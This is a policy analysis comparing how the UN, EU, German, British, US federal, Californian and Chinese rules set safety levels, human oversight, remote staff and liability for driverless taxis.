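Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the two systems behind this difference. Under type approval, which EU countries use, authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and the regulator can investigate later. Self-certification works well for something anyone can measure, like braking distance, but it offers much less protection when no standard covers how the software drives, as is still the case in the US.

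### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two texts because there are two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR No. 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

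Neither UN Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation (GTR) binds a taxi company yet. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the rules' entry into force only about a month away. Under the other treaty, a country that cannot adopt the GTR has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

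Both drafts required an automated driving system (ADS) to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Neither the drafts nor the later changes set a numerical threshold for either requirement. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the careful-driver standard, for example with a model of a reference driver or a description of careful behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). This approach is workable, but two companies could meet the standard by different measures.

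Carmakers and consumer advocates both dislike the standard's vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, told NHTSA that nobody can currently quantify the standard. It would rely on "absence of unreasonable risk" alone, but nobody has agreed on a measure of unreasonable risk either. Consumer Reports (2026) wants objective criteria that a regulator could enforce.

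One sentence in the draft GTR was far stricter, requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Taken literally, this allows no collisions that are the taxi's fault, even if nobody is hurt. Waymo's cars would already have broken this rule, since Teoh and colleagues judged the taxi to be the main contributor in at least five of 64 crashes. The industry group calls the requirement unachievable because sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop, and it is right that no company could guarantee compliance. The requirement is a reasonable design goal, but a regulator who enforced it literally would have to ban every fleet.

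### The safety case and what happens after approval

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's argument and on monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The manufacturer has to write a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. For a taxi, one claim might be that it stops for children who step out from behind parked cars. The argument would be that it slows down near parked cars and brakes within half a second, and the evidence would be results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

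Under Regulation No. 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, each country chooses who reviews it. Consumer Reports warns that without an independent check, a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The industry group replies that a review before release would amount to type approval, which NHTSA has no legal power to carry out. The group also doubts that any country has the expertise to assess a safety case that thoroughly. A lack of expertise would be a reason to train assessors, but it would also weaken the case for self-certification, because a regulator that can't assess a safety case before release will find it hard to judge after a crash.

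The draft required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK has since found that the text of Regulation No. 185 includes no specific assessment for some of its requirements. Japan has also raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising a pedestrian to choosing a path. When such a car makes a mistake, investigators may be unable to find the cause, and the safety case then has to rely mostly on test results.

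The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, approving releases, training staff and repairing faults. These procedures apply from the first design until the last car is retired, and auditors check that the company follows them. Such an audit might have caught Waymo's outdated rule about dark traffic lights before the San Francisco power cut. But as the industry group points out, an audit of procedures cannot show that the cars drive well.

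After release, the manufacturer has to record data from the cars, quickly notify the authority of critical events, and periodically report wider trends. The draft counted an injury as reportable if somebody needed medical attention. The industry group objects that this could include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also doubts that the need for a tow truck shows how serious a crash was, since a minor knock can disable a sensor and leave a driverless car unable to move. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing order on crash reports.

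The European Commission is studying warning signs that come before crashes. In a paper for the UN group, it tested simple measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883, meaning it would rate a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for spotting close following, but it would not detect a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus on an empty road.

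The UN rules on remote staff are still unfinished. In October 2026 the UK proposed separating four activities: disabling cars remotely, managing a fleet, giving a car information while it drives itself, and driving a car remotely. The first step would only define these activities. New requirements might follow for how a car must behave when the remote help it expects does not arrive, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

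Neither instrument settles who compensates an injured person. Another UK paper considers approving the driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell the system to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. It lists unclear legal responsibility among the drawbacks.

### The European Union

The EU's type-approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard is close to the French rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one.

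An annex also requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Koopman's imaginary fleet, which saves 30,000 lives but kills 10,000 children at school crossings, would pass the overall test but fail the scenario test.

The second condition is very hard to prove by driving. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per 500 million miles in a certain kind of junction scenario. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 1.5 billion miles without such a crash to show that its taxis do no worse. It therefore has to rely on simulation and track tests. The authority spot-checks the argument and runs or witnesses some tests. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art.

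The regulation doesn't require a human to stand by. It provides for an operator in the car or a "remote intervention operator" only "where applicable" to the manufacturer's safety concept. If a company relies on remote staff, they need camera views of the inside and outside of the car, passengers need a way to call them, and the authority checks what the car does when no operator is available. Tesla's practice of moving a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph would not fit this role, because these operators may not drive and the regulation allows driving by remote control only at up to 6 km/h, from within 10 metres and in direct sight.

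The rules for what happens after a crash are too weak. The car must stop and may resume only after a check confirms that it is safe, but the car's own software can do that check. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the software had misread the impact, so a check by the same software might have let the car move off again. The stricter draft GTR required the car to stay where it was unless a road safety agent directed it. The industry group complains that such an agent may take a long time to arrive. Requiring permission from remote staff, as Koopman wanted after the Cruise crash, would be a sensible compromise.

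Approval also doesn't give a company the right to run a taxi service, because member states still control traffic and local transport. The special approval route limits each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU, so a company with Waymo's present fleet of more than 4,000 cars of one type would need about three years to register it. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers, but only for cars that park themselves.

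Liability in the EU comes from other laws. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective driving system can claim from its maker without proving negligence. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm. National laws decide whether the car's owner has to pay as well.

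### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to provide a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle also needs a permit from the federal motor authority, and the relevant state authorities must approve the area where it operates.

Despite the title, this person doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, so the job is closer to remote assistance than to supervision.

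The Act also requires a vehicle that loses its radio connection to stop by itself in the safest place it can reach. This makes sense for one car in a quiet street, but in a citywide network failure it would require every driverless taxi to stop at once, much as happened in Wuhan.

German law is clearer about compensation. The keeper of the car, normally the taxi company, must carry insurance and is liable for an injury even if nobody was at fault, so the victim can claim without first finding out what went wrong in the software. For driverless operation, the Act doubles the usual liability limit for death and injury to €10 million per event.

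### Why Article 14 of the AI Act does not settle the matter

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them. That appears to rule out a taxi with nobody ready to intervene.

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, doesn't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to the vehicle laws. However, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws, including rules under the provision it used for the 2022 driverless vehicle regulation. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not make Article 14 directly binding on taxi companies.

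The Commission could add a duty of human oversight to its vehicle rules. It would not have to require a person for each car, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A well-staffed remote centre might be enough.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel this way safely and legally.

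The government must issue a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles. The second aim resembles Koopman's limit on transport as a whole, and could be missed even if every taxi drove well.

A company has to satisfy the government before its vehicles go into service, and it remains responsible for how they drive. If no one aboard could take over, the vehicle also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. The Act doesn't fix how many people the operator must employ, though it probably couldn't do this job with none. There is also a permit scheme for taxi-like services, which requires the local licensing authority's consent.

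Under a 2018 Act, an injured person claims first from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone later dies or is seriously injured. These rules go further than most regimes in naming people who must answer for a death that no driver caused. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services before then.

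### US federal law

No federal standard sets how safely a driverless car must drive. In January 2025 NHTSA acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for such a standard did not yet exist. A car with a normal steering wheel and pedals can meet all the existing standards whatever software drives it, so a company can convert one into a driverless taxi without showing NHTSA any evidence of how safely it drives.

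A car without those controls may need an exemption, because some standards assume that a driver is present. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 standards apply to such designs. The ordinary exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, and the manufacturer usually has to show that the car is as safe overall as one that complies. This exemption is the closest thing to advance approval in federal law, but it mostly concerns equipment such as mirrors and brake pedals. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to grant few exemptions and to be wary of general claims about "overall safety".

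NHTSA's main power is the recall. Federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report and repair it. Nobody has to be injured first, which is why the school bus recall was possible. The weakness of recalls is that the cars are already carrying the public when the regulator learns of the defect.

NHTSA learns of defects partly through its order that companies report crashes. In 2026 it asked to renew a shorter version of these reports for three years, describing it as less burdensome and more focused on critical information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven, whether the car had left the conditions it was designed for, and whether remote staff were involved. With those details, outsiders could calculate Tesla's and Zoox's crash rates and find out how often a wrong answer from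 remote staff leads to a crash.

NHTSA is also updating its guidance and will take comments until the end of July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary, and possible topics include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework. The bill lapses unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

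Replacing the state rules would remove the closest supervision that American robotaxis have now. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 52% of US adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how these vehicles operate, and 21% did not.

State courts handle most compensation claims, and a victim can sue the taxi company for negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product. The industry group fears that lawyers would use safety cases and incident reports as evidence, and wants to stop courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. Some protection might encourage honest reporting, but a family that has to prove a software defect usually has no way to learn what the company knew except through these documents.

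### California and China

California requires a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate driverless taxis and a permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry the public in them. The manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles and considers them safe for the stated conditions. The rules set no numerical limit on injuries. The DMV's strongest power is to restrict or suspend a permit quickly, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November.

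The state also requires a communication link between a driverless car and remote staff, so a company can't run a service with nobody standing by. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can send a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. Companies also have to keep an emergency line for first responders and direct their cars away from an area when officials ask. The manufacturer must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, but a victim can claim more in court.

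China's transport ministry issued national guidance for robotaxi services in December 2023. A fully driverless taxi may operate without a safety officer on board if the city government agrees, but the company needs at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, instead of about 70. That many staff could respond to requests from the cars much faster during a power cut, but not if the cars lost their connection to the control centre.

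Chinese cities add their own permits and rules. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car must compensate the victim when the car is responsible for a crash, and may then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. China is also preparing national technical rules. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working group that the rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

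### Harms other than injury

Critics complain that these laws are vague about harms other than injury, and the wording supports that complaint. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk covers "vehicle occupants and other road users", which leaves out a patient at home waiting for an ambulance that a stalled taxi has blocked. The definition also doesn't specify which kinds of harm count, so it is unclear how an authority should weigh a blocked tram line or a road crew that has to post a lookout.

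The rules address such harms by requiring certain behaviour. Under the EU regulation, the cars have to obey traffic rules, respond to emergency vehicles and roadworks, and avoid disrupting traffic. The draft GTR contained similar requirements. An authority can therefore object to a taxi that drives into a closed lane even if it never hurts anyone. These requirements answer much of the criticism about school buses and construction zones. They are a weaker answer for stalled cars, because the texts set no limit on how many may stop, for how long, or how close together.

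Even who counts as a possible victim is open to dispute. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN's definition of other road users. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car must handle, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further.

### A taxi with nobody standing by

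| Regime | Level of safety | Who shows it, and when | Human standing by | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | No unreasonable risk; at least a competent and careful driver | Manufacturer, to an approval authority before sale | No general duty; remote support still under discussion | Left to national law |
| UN GTR No. 26 | The same | Manufacturer; each country chooses the assessor and the timing | The same | Left to national law |
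| European Union | No more risk than manual driving, overall and in each relevant scenario | Manufacturer, to an approval authority before sale | Only if the safety concept relies on one | Maker, for defects; others under national law |
| Germany | Legal driving that puts human life first | Manufacturer and keeper, before operation | Technical supervisor | Keeper, without proof of fault |
| Great Britain (full system planned for 2027) | At least a careful and competent driver; safer roads overall | Company, to the government before use | Licensed operator who handles problems | Insurer first, then possibly the maker |
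| US federal law | No specific level; no unreasonable risk | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA checks mostly afterwards | None | Company or maker, under state law |
| California | Safe for the stated conditions | Manufacturer, to state agencies before service | Remote staff with a link to the car | Company or maker, in court |
| China | Varies with local permits; national rules in preparation | Company, to the authorities before service | One remote officer per three cars, under the 2023 guidance | In Shenzhen, owner or manager first |

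US federal law would allow a taxi with no human standing by, because it has no rule on the subject. In a state that also had no rule, a company could lawfully run such a service until a defect led to a recall. The EU regulation would allow the vehicle if the manufacturer could show that it needs no remote help, but a member state could still refuse the service. The UN instruments also appear not to rule out such a taxi. Germany, California and China's guidance would not allow one, and the British system almost certainly would not either.

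Even the stricter regimes don't require one person to watch each car and brake when the software makes a mistake. China comes closest, but an officer responsible for three cars can't watch them all closely at once. The people these laws require can respond when a car signals for help, talk to a frightened passenger or get a stalled taxi out of the way of a fire engine. When a car doesn't detect its own mistake, the law relies on the evidence the company gathered beforehand and on penalties and repairs afterward.
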